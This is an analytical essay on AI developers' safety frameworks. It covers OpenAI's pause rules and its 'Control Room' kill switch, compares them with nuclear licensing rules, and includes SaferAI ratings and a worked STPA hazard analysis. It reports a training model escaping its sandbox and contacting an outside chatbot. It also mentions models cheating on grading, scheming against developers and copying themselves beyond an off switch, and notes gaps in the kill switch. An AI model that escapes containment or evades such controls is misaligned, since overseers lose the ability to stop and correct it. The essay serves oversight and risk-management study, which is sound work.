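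The 2025 framework partly explains the two-week pause. It requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at that level. But OpenAI gave the Hugging Face breach as a separate reason and wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the framework. The pause seems to have been mostly an ad hoc decision, made with the framework in mind.

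In the same announcement, OpenAI described a new procedure for stopping individual runs. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is well designed because uncertainty is enough reason to pause, without proof that the model is doing something dangerous.

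On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that monitoring caught the escape quickly and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped.

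Escaping a sandbox seems to violate a critical security boundary. If OpenAI classified it that way, staff should have stopped the run after half an hour, and it took them about two and a half hours. They had the alert, but apparently did not know whether they had the authority to stop the run themselves once the automatic stop had failed.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models more generally. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The August procedure covered the run that had escaped, but OpenAI had published no rule requiring it to stop the others. In an essay quoted in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said the stop put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and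 that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest to what a written rule would produce. OpenAI says it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. But its framework doesn't define "sufficiently minimized", so an outsider cannot tell whether the rule required OpenAI to withhold the model or would also have allowed a release. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

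Anthropic was less willing to stop at first. In August, it argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It halted external cyber evaluations that year. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic also delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which it described as independent of any safety incidents.

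Both look like ad hoc decisions. Version 3.4 has no cyber threshold and no rule about when to suspend outside evaluations. It allows Anthropic to delay a training run whenever the company thinks this is wise, but requires a delay only in the scenarios in the appendix.

The companies used their discretion reasonably well in these cases, and OpenAI in particular stopped more than its framework required. But a company that is not required to stop could carry on without breaking a promise. Competitors also learn little from unwritten decisions about what the company will do next time. That is a problem for Anthropic's appendix, which commits Anthropic to matching careful competitors only if it has strong evidence that they are careful.

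### Control Room and the 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for tracking and stopping research work. The system, announced on 9 November 2026, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, and the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room. If the job involves a model acting as an agent, it must be linked to an approved safety case.
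2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue.
4. If someone, or the monitoring system, has ordered a stop, Control Room has marked the ID as terminated and the engine refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions because there are so many requests. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

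OpenAI put the switch in the inference engine because research code is decentralised and changes often, so each team would otherwise have to build and maintain its own stopping mechanism. The inference engine also has fewer routes to protect, and the switch works even if the job's own code doesn't respond to a shutdown instruction. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. This default already covered all of OpenAI's frontier research when the system was announced, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Customer-facing models run on separate, more centralised systems, which OpenAI says it can already take down.

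Control Room would probably have made the September run much easier to stop. But it cuts off the model's output, and the rest of the job may continue, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. A program the model had already written and launched could presumably keep running. The switch also can't undo anything the model has already done, such as copying a file to an outside server.

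The 35 seconds also start only when Control Room receives the order. Under OpenAI's August targets, the alert may take 30 minutes, and staff then have up to 30 more to rule out a false alarm. A stop could therefore take just over an hour if everyone is on schedule, and the 35 seconds make up about 1% of that time.

Ordering a stop automatically avoids most of this delay, but someone must decide in advance which signals justify it. The monitor is an AI model that can raise an alarm or pause a job directly, depending on the risk, as 凤凰网 reports. For example, a model reaching the internet during training triggers an automatic stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

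That is a good choice because frontier training no longer involves live internet access, so there is rarely an innocent explanation. Other signals are harder to interpret. For example, a model that reasons at length about how its work will be graded may be planning to cheat or trying to understand the task.

If the monitor stops jobs on ambiguous evidence, researchers will lose a lot of work and may press for a less sensitive setting. If it stops them only on clear proof, it may act too late. Outsiders can't judge which mistake OpenAI is closer to making. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs Control Room has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms.

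### How a reactor stops

Nuclear regulators settle many of these questions before a plant starts operating. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on technical specifications, 10 CFR 50.36, requires reactor licences to include several kinds of limit. *Safety limits* on physical variables, such as temperature and pressure, protect the barriers that contain radioactive material. Automatic devices must be set to act before a variable reaches its safety limit. The licence also sets minimum performance levels for the equipment that safe operation depends on. If equipment falls below its minimum, the operator must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the licence permits.

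If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, notify the Commission, and record the cause and what it has done to prevent a recurrence. The operator cannot restart the reactor until the Commission authorises it.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule and Control Room have some of the same features, including stopping by default and being able to act without waiting for a person. The largest difference is in restarting, because OpenAI decided for itself when to resume after its stops in August and September, while it was losing ground to competitors every day.

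AI companies have a reasonable excuse for not setting numerical limits like a reactor's. No instrument reliably measures whether a model is about to do something dangerous, the way a gauge measures pressure. That excuse doesn't apply to restarting a model, because an outside body could judge whether the fix was adequate by reading the company's account of what went wrong and questioning its staff. Anthropic supports a broader version of this idea, writing that third parties should ideally determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

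The same rule also requires the operator to derive a reactor's limits from the plant's safety analysis report, which examines possible accidents and how the plant would respond. OpenAI, by contrast, has developed its procedures largely in response to accidents. It adopted the 30-minute rule after the Hugging Face breach, and introduced Control Room after a run failed to stop.

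## The argument that the frameworks lack systematic hazard identification

Several researchers think the frameworks prepare AI companies for dangers they already know about but not for others, because the companies have not shown how they look for dangers. Similarly, a company that writes an emergency procedure after each accident is better prepared for a repeat of that accident, but not for a different one.

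Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, makes the argument most directly. A few months earlier, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, had named the lack of systematic risk identification as one of three critical deficiencies in the companies' policies. The other two were the lack of a defined limit on acceptable risk and the lack of quantitative estimates. Put together, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

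1. Thresholds, tests and mitigations guard only against dangers that a company has already listed.
2. To be confident that the list has no serious gap, people need a method of finding dangers whose coverage they can check.
3. The published frameworks describe no such method.
4. Usable methods exist.
5. So companies should adopt one and publish it.

*Systematic hazard identification* means finding hazards by a stated, repeatable procedure whose coverage others can check. An expert's guess wouldn't count, even if it were right, because nobody else could repeat it or tell what it had missed.

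### Dangers outside the list

A company can overlook hazards even within a risk domain it tracks. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once. A company might assume that a model could help someone make a biological weapon only by using knowledge from its training. It would then test what the model knows, and might remove dangerous papers from the training data. But if the model can read very long documents, a user could supply those papers and ask for help with them. The company's tests would miss this route even though it tracks biological weapons as a risk.

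Mitigations depend on the list less than thresholds and tests do. Strong security protects a model's weights from theft whatever the thief's purpose, and a sandbox can contain behaviour that nobody predicted. Such measures give a company some protection even against dangers it has overlooked.

However, companies set the strength of these general protections according to the dangers they have listed, so an unlisted danger is covered only as far as the listed ones require. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the top cyber level. If Astra had instead been equally dangerous in a way that OpenAI didn't track, OpenAI would have kept the old controls.

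### Why confidence needs a method

A company could try to become confident in its list without a systematic method, for example by learning from accidents, which is largely how aviation became safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that this may not work for advanced AI because some of the harms could be irreversible or global, and dangerous abilities may appear before anyone has developed safeguards against them.

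*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Oxford, describes other limitations of records of past incidents. Many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or severe ones. They also can't contain events that have never happened.

Nine of the twelve companies with frameworks track between two and four risk domains, mostly drawn from cyberattack, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies can read each other's frameworks, and a company that copies a rival's list also copies its gaps, so this overlap is weaker evidence that the lists are sound than it would be if each company had searched independently.

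Mylius points out that the ISO 31000 standard calls for organisations to identify risks systematically. Ziosi and colleagues say this process should produce a *risk register* that lists the risks and documents the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used, and what changed between versions. An outsider could then tell whether an organisation had considered a danger and rejected it or had overlooked it.

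Cohere says it leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, because studies of their likelihood remain "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This is a weak reason, since immature research on a danger doesn't show that the danger is small. But even a limited explanation is useful because critics can dispute it. Most of the other companies give little or no explanation for what they exclude.

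### What the companies say about finding risks

Mylius looked at the frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were using in early 2025, and an OpenAI framework from before its April 2025 rewrite. Drawing on two surveys, one of them by METR, he described the companies' methods as "workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting". He found no description of a systematic method.

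Two workshops with different experts might produce different lists of hazards, and nobody could say which list was more complete. Workshops are still a good source of ideas, since an experienced virologist may think of something that no procedure would bring up.

The later 2025 frameworks vary a lot in their wording. The table mostly uses passages quoted or summarised in the SaferAI ratings, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

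| Company | What its 2025 framework says about finding or choosing risks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tracks dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Refers to "independent validation of threat modeling and risk assessment results". |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Works from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. |
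| Meta | Uses "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios" for each catastrophic outcome, and maps what could cause them. |
| Nvidia | Keeps a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" and may test for "emerging risks". |
| xAI | May survey employees about important future developments in AI. |
| Amazon and G42 | Indicate that red-teaming may bring out new risks. |

OpenAI's criteria determine which candidate dangers it will track, but not how it finds the candidates. The requirement that a danger be measurable is also a little worrying, because the dangers people understand least are often the hardest to measure. OpenAI keeps some of these as research topics, but sets no thresholds for them.

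Meta comes closest to describing a method for identifying hazards. It starts from a catastrophic outcome and works back through the events that could cause it, which should reveal routes that a list of capabilities would miss. But Meta has to choose the outcomes first, and it chose them from only two domains. Nvidia's repository sounds like a risk register, and Nvidia links the hazards in it to particular assets. But an outsider can't tell how Nvidia fills the repository or how anyone would notice a missing entry.

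Some companies have become less specific over time. A beta version of OpenAI's framework included a "dedicated workstream for identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk", and OpenAI admitted that its categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". The SaferAI researchers found no equivalent commitment in the 2025 version. Google DeepMind used to say it would update a model's safety case through red-teaming and revisions to its threat models. In version 3.0 of its framework, it says only that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release.

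Anthropic has moved somewhat in the other direction, because its Risk Reports must give its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. But these criteria, like OpenAI's, only select among risks that have already been identified.

The claim that the frameworks describe no systematic method for identifying hazards holds for the 2025 versions and for Anthropic's July 2026 policy. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, which could be the first exception among the largest developers if it includes such a method.

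### How the ratings were calculated

SaferAI's researchers tried to measure the gap by scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

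Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%. For identifying risks, they ranged from 7% to 32%, with a median of 16%. This area has three parts:

- *Known risks* (40% of the area). The company covers the main dangers in the research literature and justifies any that it leaves out.
- *Unknown risks* (20%). Before release, its own staff and outsiders search for dangers that nobody has listed. The company explains why they have enough time, expertise and access to the model.
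- *Risk modelling* (40%). The company publishes step-by-step scenarios and the method behind them, and independent experts review them.

| Company | Known risks | Unknown risks | Risk modelling | Identifying risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 38% | 0% | 29% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 63% | 0% | 18% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 25% | 7% | 15% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 18% | 0% | 41% | 23% | 21% |
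| Google DeepMind | 43% | 0% | 13% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 0% | 5% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 13% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 31% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 18% | 7% | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 13% | 0% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 9% | 7% | 8% |

OpenAI's score for identifying risks, for example, is 0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18, or about 32%. This is the highest score in this area, even though OpenAI scored 0 for looking for unknown risks.

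The column for unknown risks is the most relevant to Mylius's argument. Nine companies scored zero and the best scored 10%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75% in governance but only 10% on unknown risks. To do much better, it would have to borrow practices from another industry or develop new ones.

The total scores are much less informative about this argument, because the search for unknown risks makes up only 5% of the total (a fifth of a quarter). If Anthropic fully described a perfect process for finding new dangers, its total would rise only from 34% to 39%.

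Meta did better on a separate criterion, scoring 63% for its commitments to look for new dangers after a model's release and add them to its risk assessment. This is valuable, but a search that starts after release could come too late for the worst dangers.

### How much the ratings prove

The raters assessed whether a company describes a process, not how well it works. A company could score well with a badly designed search, so even a high score would not show that its list of hazards was complete. Raters also have to use judgement, because the line between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed" isn't sharp.

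The critics are also less independent of each other than they appear. Three of the six people who wrote the ratings also wrote the Campos paper, which supplied the criteria, so the ratings can't show that the criteria were the right ones. One of the three, Henry Papadatos, also co-wrote the Oxford survey. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the ratings.

These are good reasons not to take a difference of a few percentage points seriously. They matter less for the zeros, which were given because a public document lacked a relevant passage. The raters published their quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company that had described a search for unknown risks could cite the page where it did so.

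### Whether usable methods exist

Engineers have been finding hazards systematically for decades. Campos and colleagues point to nuclear power and aviation, where analysts work forwards from an initial fault to its consequences and backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Mylius favours System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, cars, rail and defence, but he doesn't claim that it is the only method that would work.

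Ziosi and colleagues are more cautious about the classical methods, many of which engineers developed for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. A frontier model has no single purpose, and its behaviour depends on the instructions, tools and software around it. Many harms may also emerge only after other businesses have built the model into their products, long after the developer's first assessment.

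The survey sorts its open problems by type, which helps show how far this objection goes. One problem is that companies concentrate on what a model can do and pay less attention to how they deploy it, what it can access and how people interact with it. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a shortcoming in implementation, which means people broadly know what to do but haven't done it. Another is how to find risks that arise from complex interactions or that nobody has seen before. They class this as a challenge to traditional risk management itself.

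Suppose a company wants to let a model read its employees' email and send replies. An analyst can list what the model would be able to see, whom it could write to, who would check the messages and what would happen if nobody did. Existing methods are well suited to this, but they are much less help in working out what would happen if thousands of businesses did the same and their models began negotiating with each other. Ziosi and colleagues relay a similar warning about fishbone diagrams, which organise the possible causes of an event. These diagrams can help in uncertain situations but are ill-suited to risks such as competition between developers.

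Usable methods exist for dangers that arise within a system the company can describe, including its own staff, software and procedures. These dangers include much of what companies currently leave out. For dangers that emerge from society as a whole, the claim that usable methods exist is at best partly true.

A related objection is that the methods rely on judgement, so two teams using the same method could get different results. Mylius accepts that STPA is qualitative but argues that expert judgement may be the most appropriate tool when there is little data and the possible harm is severe. Estimates based on past frequencies can fail completely for unprecedented events. A written procedure also makes it easier to find where the teams disagreed.

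### Nothing published or nothing done

The most obvious objection to this argument is that companies may use good methods without publishing them. The ratings can't rule this out, because SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks. They acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices and a brief document could score lower than one with weak practices and a detailed document.

There is good evidence that the companies' published frameworks contain no systematic method for identifying hazards, but the same evidence does little to show that the companies don't have one.

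There is also some evidence that companies do more than their frameworks mention. In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems without being limited to preset categories. The raters gave it no credit for this because they could not tell from its framework whether it still did so. Campos and colleagues write that the document OpenAI published with GPT-4o provides a good foundation for a systematic search for new hazards. These examples show that the companies have done some work on identifying hazards, but not that either has a repeatable method whose coverage can be checked.

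California's law also gives companies a reason to leave things out of their frameworks. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so each additional promise carries some legal risk. A careful lawyer might advise a company to run a thorough process but describe it vaguely. However, publishing a promise doesn't guarantee that a company will keep it. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

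The two claims support different conclusions. The weak claim is enough to justify asking companies to publish their methods. If a company already has a method, describing it publicly would take little work, and the company could keep the dangerous details of particular scenarios private. Knowing that analysts check every tool a model can use, for example, would not help anyone build a weapon.

The conclusion that companies should *adopt* a method holds only if the strong claim is true, or at least has a good chance of being true. Mylius accordingly asks every developer to describe or reference its method in its framework, but recommends a trial of STPA only for companies that have no structured method.

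Publication also matters for one of the purposes supporters had for these policies. Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he hoped they would help people reach consensus and common knowledge about AI risks, partly by tying capabilities to threat models. An unpublished method can make the company that uses it safer, but it doesn't give anyone else that knowledge.

### Concentrating on the worst dangers

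Another objection is that a broad search wastes effort, because a few dangers, such as engineered pandemics, could be so much worse than the rest that companies should spend nearly all their time on them. Mylius attributes the general approach to Karnofsky's 2024 work on *tripwires*, specific capabilities that would trigger protections. People choose tripwires from plausible threat models with very high potential for damage.

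Mylius largely agrees. He writes that a company that has already identified hazards of particular concern should work on preventing those instead of trying to cover everything. A systematic method can still help because it records which failures could lead to which losses, so analysts can start with the worst loss and follow only the failures that lead to it.

This reply narrows the argument, which no longer requires a company to examine every danger in equal depth. But the company still has to find the extreme dangers before it can concentrate on them, and a tripwire protects only against the threat model it is based on. The case of long documents shows that a company could concentrate on the right danger and still miss one of the main routes to it.

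A sensible compromise would be to search broadly but briefly for hazards, then study the few worst in detail. A team with 100 days could spend 10 on the search and still have 90 for biological weapons. The search is justified if the chance of finding an equally serious hazard that nobody had noticed is worth more than the risk reduction from another 10 days on biological weapons. This is quite likely for a team that has spent years on biological weapons and never done a broad search. It is less likely for a small company that has only just begun to protect against the obvious dangers.

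### Short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in January 2025 that if powerful AI arrives soon, companies are unlikely to make *high-assurance* safety cases, which are arguments strong enough to make people highly confident that a system is safe. As Mylius reports the argument, companies would struggle to achieve good enough security and to deal with models that scheme against them.

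If this is right, it weakens one of the main reasons for systematic hazard identification. Mylius argues that high assurance is impossible without a systematic method. But a company that won't reach high assurance anyway has no reason to use such a method unless it helps in some other way.

Mylius replies that hazard identification helps even when a company releases a model without a strong safety case, because the company still has to judge the risk and will judge it better if it knows more of the ways things could go wrong. A company that can implement only a few safeguards has more reason to find out where they are most needed.

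Time pressure is a more practical problem, since a company in a close race may not want to wait for an analysis. Campos and colleagues suggest doing most of the work before the final training run, because a company can model risks, set limits and plan mitigations without the finished model. It would then need only to measure the model and search for unexpected dangers during training and before release. This would reduce the delay, but a company that found an unexpected danger a week before release would still have to choose between delaying the release and going ahead without analyzing the risk.

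A rushed company could also produce an impressive document that changes nothing. A list of hazards is useful only if someone with authority has to respond to it. Mylius cites the Nimrod Review, which drew lessons about safety cases from the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan, and concludes that hazard analysis should stay focused on action.

### No method can prove completeness

Mylius describes the goal as a high level of certainty that no significant risk has been missed. One objection is that no procedure can guarantee that it has found every danger. Even if such certainty requires a systematic method, using one may not be enough to achieve it.

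The argument requires only a way to check coverage, which is a weaker requirement than proof of completeness. Suppose a company lists five groups of people who could affect a model, such as customers, employees and thieves, and six things that each group could do. A reviewer can check that the company considered all 30 combinations and question its reasons for dismissing any. If a workshop had instead produced a list of 30 dangers without this structure, the reviewer could question each one but would have no way to see which dangers had been left out.

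The grid could still be missing a row. If all five groups consist of people, the analysis will omit attacks that a model launches on its own initiative, as Anterola and colleagues' ten cyber pathways did. But a reviewer who sees the grid can notice that every row is about people and ask why.

A more serious version of the objection is that a structured list might create false confidence. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that taxonomies, which sort risks into categories, can seem complete when little evidence supports them. A company that had filled in every category might then relax protections that would have helped against an unlisted danger, in which case the method would do more harm than good.

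Campos and colleagues' proposal would partly prevent this by combining structured and unstructured searches. A company would start with the known risks and model how they could cause harm. Its staff and outsiders would then explore the AI model without preset categories, and the company would use any serious findings to revise its risk models. If the explorers kept finding dangers that the structured analysis had missed, the company would have evidence that its method was poor. None of the twelve companies firmly commits to using red-team findings to revise its risk models, and the highest score on that criterion was 10%.

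## How systematic hazard analysis works

Engineers have many procedures for the structured part of such a search. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) collected more than 100 risk assessment techniques, mainly from an international standard and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and picked ten that AI companies could use. The petrol depot is simple enough to show how four of the best-known techniques work and where they fall short.

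### Four older methods

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which began in the US military in the 1940s, is a method for working out what would happen if each part of a system failed. Analysts fill in a worksheet with the ways each part could fail, the causes and the effects. At the depot, one row might record that dirt could make the level gauge stick and that the tank would then overflow. But the tank could also overflow with every part working, if two operators correctly followed their instructions and each sent it a delivery when it had room for only one. The worksheet would not include this case, because every row starts with a failure.

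A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) is a method from the chemical industry for finding ways a process could deviate from what its designers intended. In a workshop, a facilitator takes a group through the process one part at a time, prompting them with guide words such as "no", "less" and "more". The group records possible deviations in a worksheet, with their causes and effects. Asking about "more" petrol in the tank could well lead the group to the double delivery, so HAZOP can find some accidents in which nothing breaks. It is less useful when the designers' intention was itself a mistake, because a process that works as intended has no deviation to find.

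A *fault tree* shows which combinations of events could cause a particular accident. Engineers on a US missile programme developed the method in the early 1960s. Analysts put the accident at the top of a diagram and work back through its causes, joining them with AND and OR. At the depot, for example, the tank overflows if the gauge sticks AND the cut-off switch fails. If analysts know how often each event happens, they can also calculate how likely the accident is. They could add the double delivery as another branch, but if they were looking for faults, the method would not prompt them to think of it.

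A *bow-tie diagram*, which became popular in the oil and gas industry, has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts then add measures that should block each path from a cause to the event and from the event to a consequence. In Koessler and Schuett's AI example, the event is a model copying itself. One cause is that the model has access to spare hardware, and a company could block this path by requiring several people to approve such access. One consequence is that the off switch does not work on some copies, so the company would also want a way to detect copies automatically.

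Bow-ties treat each path as a straight line, so they can miss a measure that prevents one accident and contributes to another. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft with software that stopped its pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, where it would be dangerous. When the plane landed on a very wet runway, its wheels skimmed over the water and the software did not detect that it had landed. The pilots could not reverse the thrust, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. A bow-tie for "reverse thrust in flight" would have correctly shown the software lock as a protection, but not that the lock could contribute to an accident on landing.

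Koessler and Schuett recommend bow-ties to AI companies because they are simple and focus on protective measures. They leave out the other three methods, which they describe as traditional techniques for hardware reliability that may be too simple for catastrophic risks from AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) also passes over bow-ties. It argues that they need a clear triggering event, which may not exist if people lose control of an AI system gradually.

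### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The *STPA Primer* explains that older techniques are based on reliability theory and look for components that could fail. STPA also looks for accidents caused by design flaws or by interactions between components that all work. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which the people and software in charge of a system must keep it within certain limits.

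The basic unit of the method is a control loop. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, illustrates it with a spacecraft that crashed while landing:

- The *controller* is the software in charge of the thrusters.
- Its *control actions* are the commands it can give, such as switching the thrusters off.
- *Feedback* comes from sensors that should detect when the spacecraft touches the ground.
- The *process model* is what the controller takes to be true, based on that feedback. Engineers call this a belief, even when the controller is a computer.
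- The *control algorithm* is the rule that turns beliefs into commands. Here, the rule is to switch off the thrusters once the spacecraft has landed.

Leveson and Thomas describe how the Mars Polar Lander's software switched off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface. The legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the software interpreted the resulting sensor signals as a touchdown. Such false signals were normal for this kind of sensor, but the software's requirements did not mention them. An engineer who checked each component against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

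The same loop can describe a group of people. A company's safety committee forms beliefs about a model from test reports, applies its rules and gives orders. It can also make the lander's mistake of acting correctly on a false belief.

### Step one: name the losses and hazards

In this invented example, an AI company has a safety committee that can order a hold on a model's release. The company wants to know how this arrangement could go wrong.

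STPA begins with the losses. The company could include damage to its reputation or the theft of its research, but this example has only one:

**L-1:** Many people die or suffer serious injury because someone misuses a released model.

The analysts then draw a boundary around the parts of the system that the company has some control over. These include its staff, its procedures and the model it offers to customers. Criminals and the shops that sell laboratory equipment are outside the boundary. A hazard has to be a state of the system inside it:

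**H-1:** A model is in use whose safeguards are weaker than its capabilities require.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep the list of hazards short, usually no more than seven to ten, and to state each one in terms of the whole system. "A tester makes a mistake" would not qualify as a hazard, because it is one possible cause of H-1. Analysts who start from particular causes tend to overlook the less obvious ones.

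The handbook also warns against using words such as "unsafe" to describe a hazard, because the description should specify what would make the system unsafe. H-1 comes close to breaking this rule because it doesn't specify what a model's capabilities "require", so two members of the committee could disagree about the same model. The company would need a separate standard to settle the question, such as capability thresholds with matching safeguards.

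Each hazard can be inverted to give a constraint that the system must satisfy. For H-1, the constraint is that the safeguards of every model in use must be at least as strong as its capabilities require. If the company breaks this constraint, a second one requires it to notice the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model before anyone does serious harm with it. Carlucci and colleagues use almost the same hazard in their analysis of a generic AI company and derive the same two kinds of constraint.

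### Step two: draw the control structure

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. Controllers go above the people or things they control, with arrows pointing down for orders and up for feedback. The table gives the same information for the invented company.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Safety committee | Sets the committee's powers and can overrule it | The committee's recommendations |
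| Safety committee | Release team | Orders a hold on a release and lifts it | The testing team's reports and the release schedule |
| Release team | The model customers use | Opens or closes access and installs new versions | Usage records and alerts about misuse |
| Training team | The model before release | Trains it further | Training scores |

An arrow means only that someone can send an order or a report. The later steps examine whether they will send it on time, and whether the recipient will obey the order or believe the report.

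Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram sometimes makes a flaw obvious before the analysis begins. This diagram shows two such flaws. The training team can change the model, but the committee gets no feedback about further training. Alerts about misuse go to the release team, although the committee decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

A real company would have many more controllers. The handbook recommends starting with a rough diagram and adding detail where the analysis needs it. The testing team, for example, can first appear in the diagram as a single source of reports, even if it has 40 people in three countries.

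### Step three: find the unsafe control actions

The analysts now ask whether each control action could lead to a hazard if the controller doesn't give it, if the controller does give it, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.

The table applies these questions to the committee's order to hold a release.

| Question | Label | Unsafe control action |
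|---|---|---|
| Missing | UCA-1 | The committee does not order a hold when a model that is due for release has safeguards weaker than its capabilities require. [H-1] |
| Given | UCA-2 | The committee orders a hold on an update that would repair weak safeguards in a model customers already use. [H-1] |
| Mistimed | UCA-3 | The committee orders a hold on an inadequately protected model after customers have gained access to it. [H-1] |
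| Wrong duration | UCA-4 | The committee lifts a hold before the company has strengthened the model's safeguards and tested them again. [H-1] |

UCA-2 is the easiest of these to miss. Holding a new version keeps the old version in use, and the old version may be more dangerous. People may not look for this harm because they tend to think of a hold as the cautious choice. A committee that automatically held every release it had doubts about would sometimes cause the hazard it was trying to prevent.

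Every entry must specify the circumstances in which the action is unsafe, because an order that was dangerous in all circumstances should not be in the design at all. These must be the actual circumstances, not what the committee believes them to be. An entry such as "The committee does not order a hold because it thinks the model is harmless" would mix the unsafe action with one of its causes, which belong in the next step.

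The question about duration applies only to actions that continue over time, such as a hold, which lasts until the committee lifts it. If the committee had instead issued separate "stop" and "go" orders, the analysts would have found UCA-4 by asking whether the "go" order could come too early.

The analysts should not delete an entry because some other protection exists. For example, they should keep UCA-1 even if the company expects its customer monitoring to catch any misuse. In STPA, analysts assume the worst case, in which the monitoring fails too. The company would also want its committee to order the hold however good the monitoring was.

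Leveson and Thomas claim that the four categories are "provably complete", meaning that no control action can be unsafe in any other way. Complete categories don't guarantee a complete analysis, because analysts can overlook the circumstances that make a control action dangerous, and they won't ask about any control action missing from their diagram.

### Step four: find the causes

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Following the handbook, analysts look for causes at several places in the control loop. The controller might break down, follow a bad rule, receive a bad instruction from another controller or believe something false. To explain a false belief, analysts trace the controller's feedback to its source.

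For UCA-1, the committee might not order a hold because it believes that the model lacks a dangerous ability. One way this could happen is as follows:

The testing team examines the model on 1 March and correctly reports that it cannot give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. The training team then spends three more weeks improving the model's scientific reasoning, which also makes it able to give that help. On 25 March the committee reads the report, assumes it describes the model about to be released, and allows the release.

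The company's design was flawed because it allowed a model to change after testing without the committee finding out. As with the lander, no part failed. The testers' report was accurate, the trainers did their job and the committee followed its rules.

The analysts also ask how someone could deliberately tamper with the feedback. For instance, a manager who wants the release to go ahead might remove a worrying result from the summary that reaches the committee.

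For UCA-3, the committee does order a hold, but too late:

Suppose the testing team reports a dangerous result on Friday evening for a model due out on Monday morning. Under its charter, the committee "advises on" releases. The chair thinks only the chief executive can order a hold, while the chief executive assumes the chair has already ordered one. The release team hears nothing and opens access on schedule, a day before the committee orders the hold.

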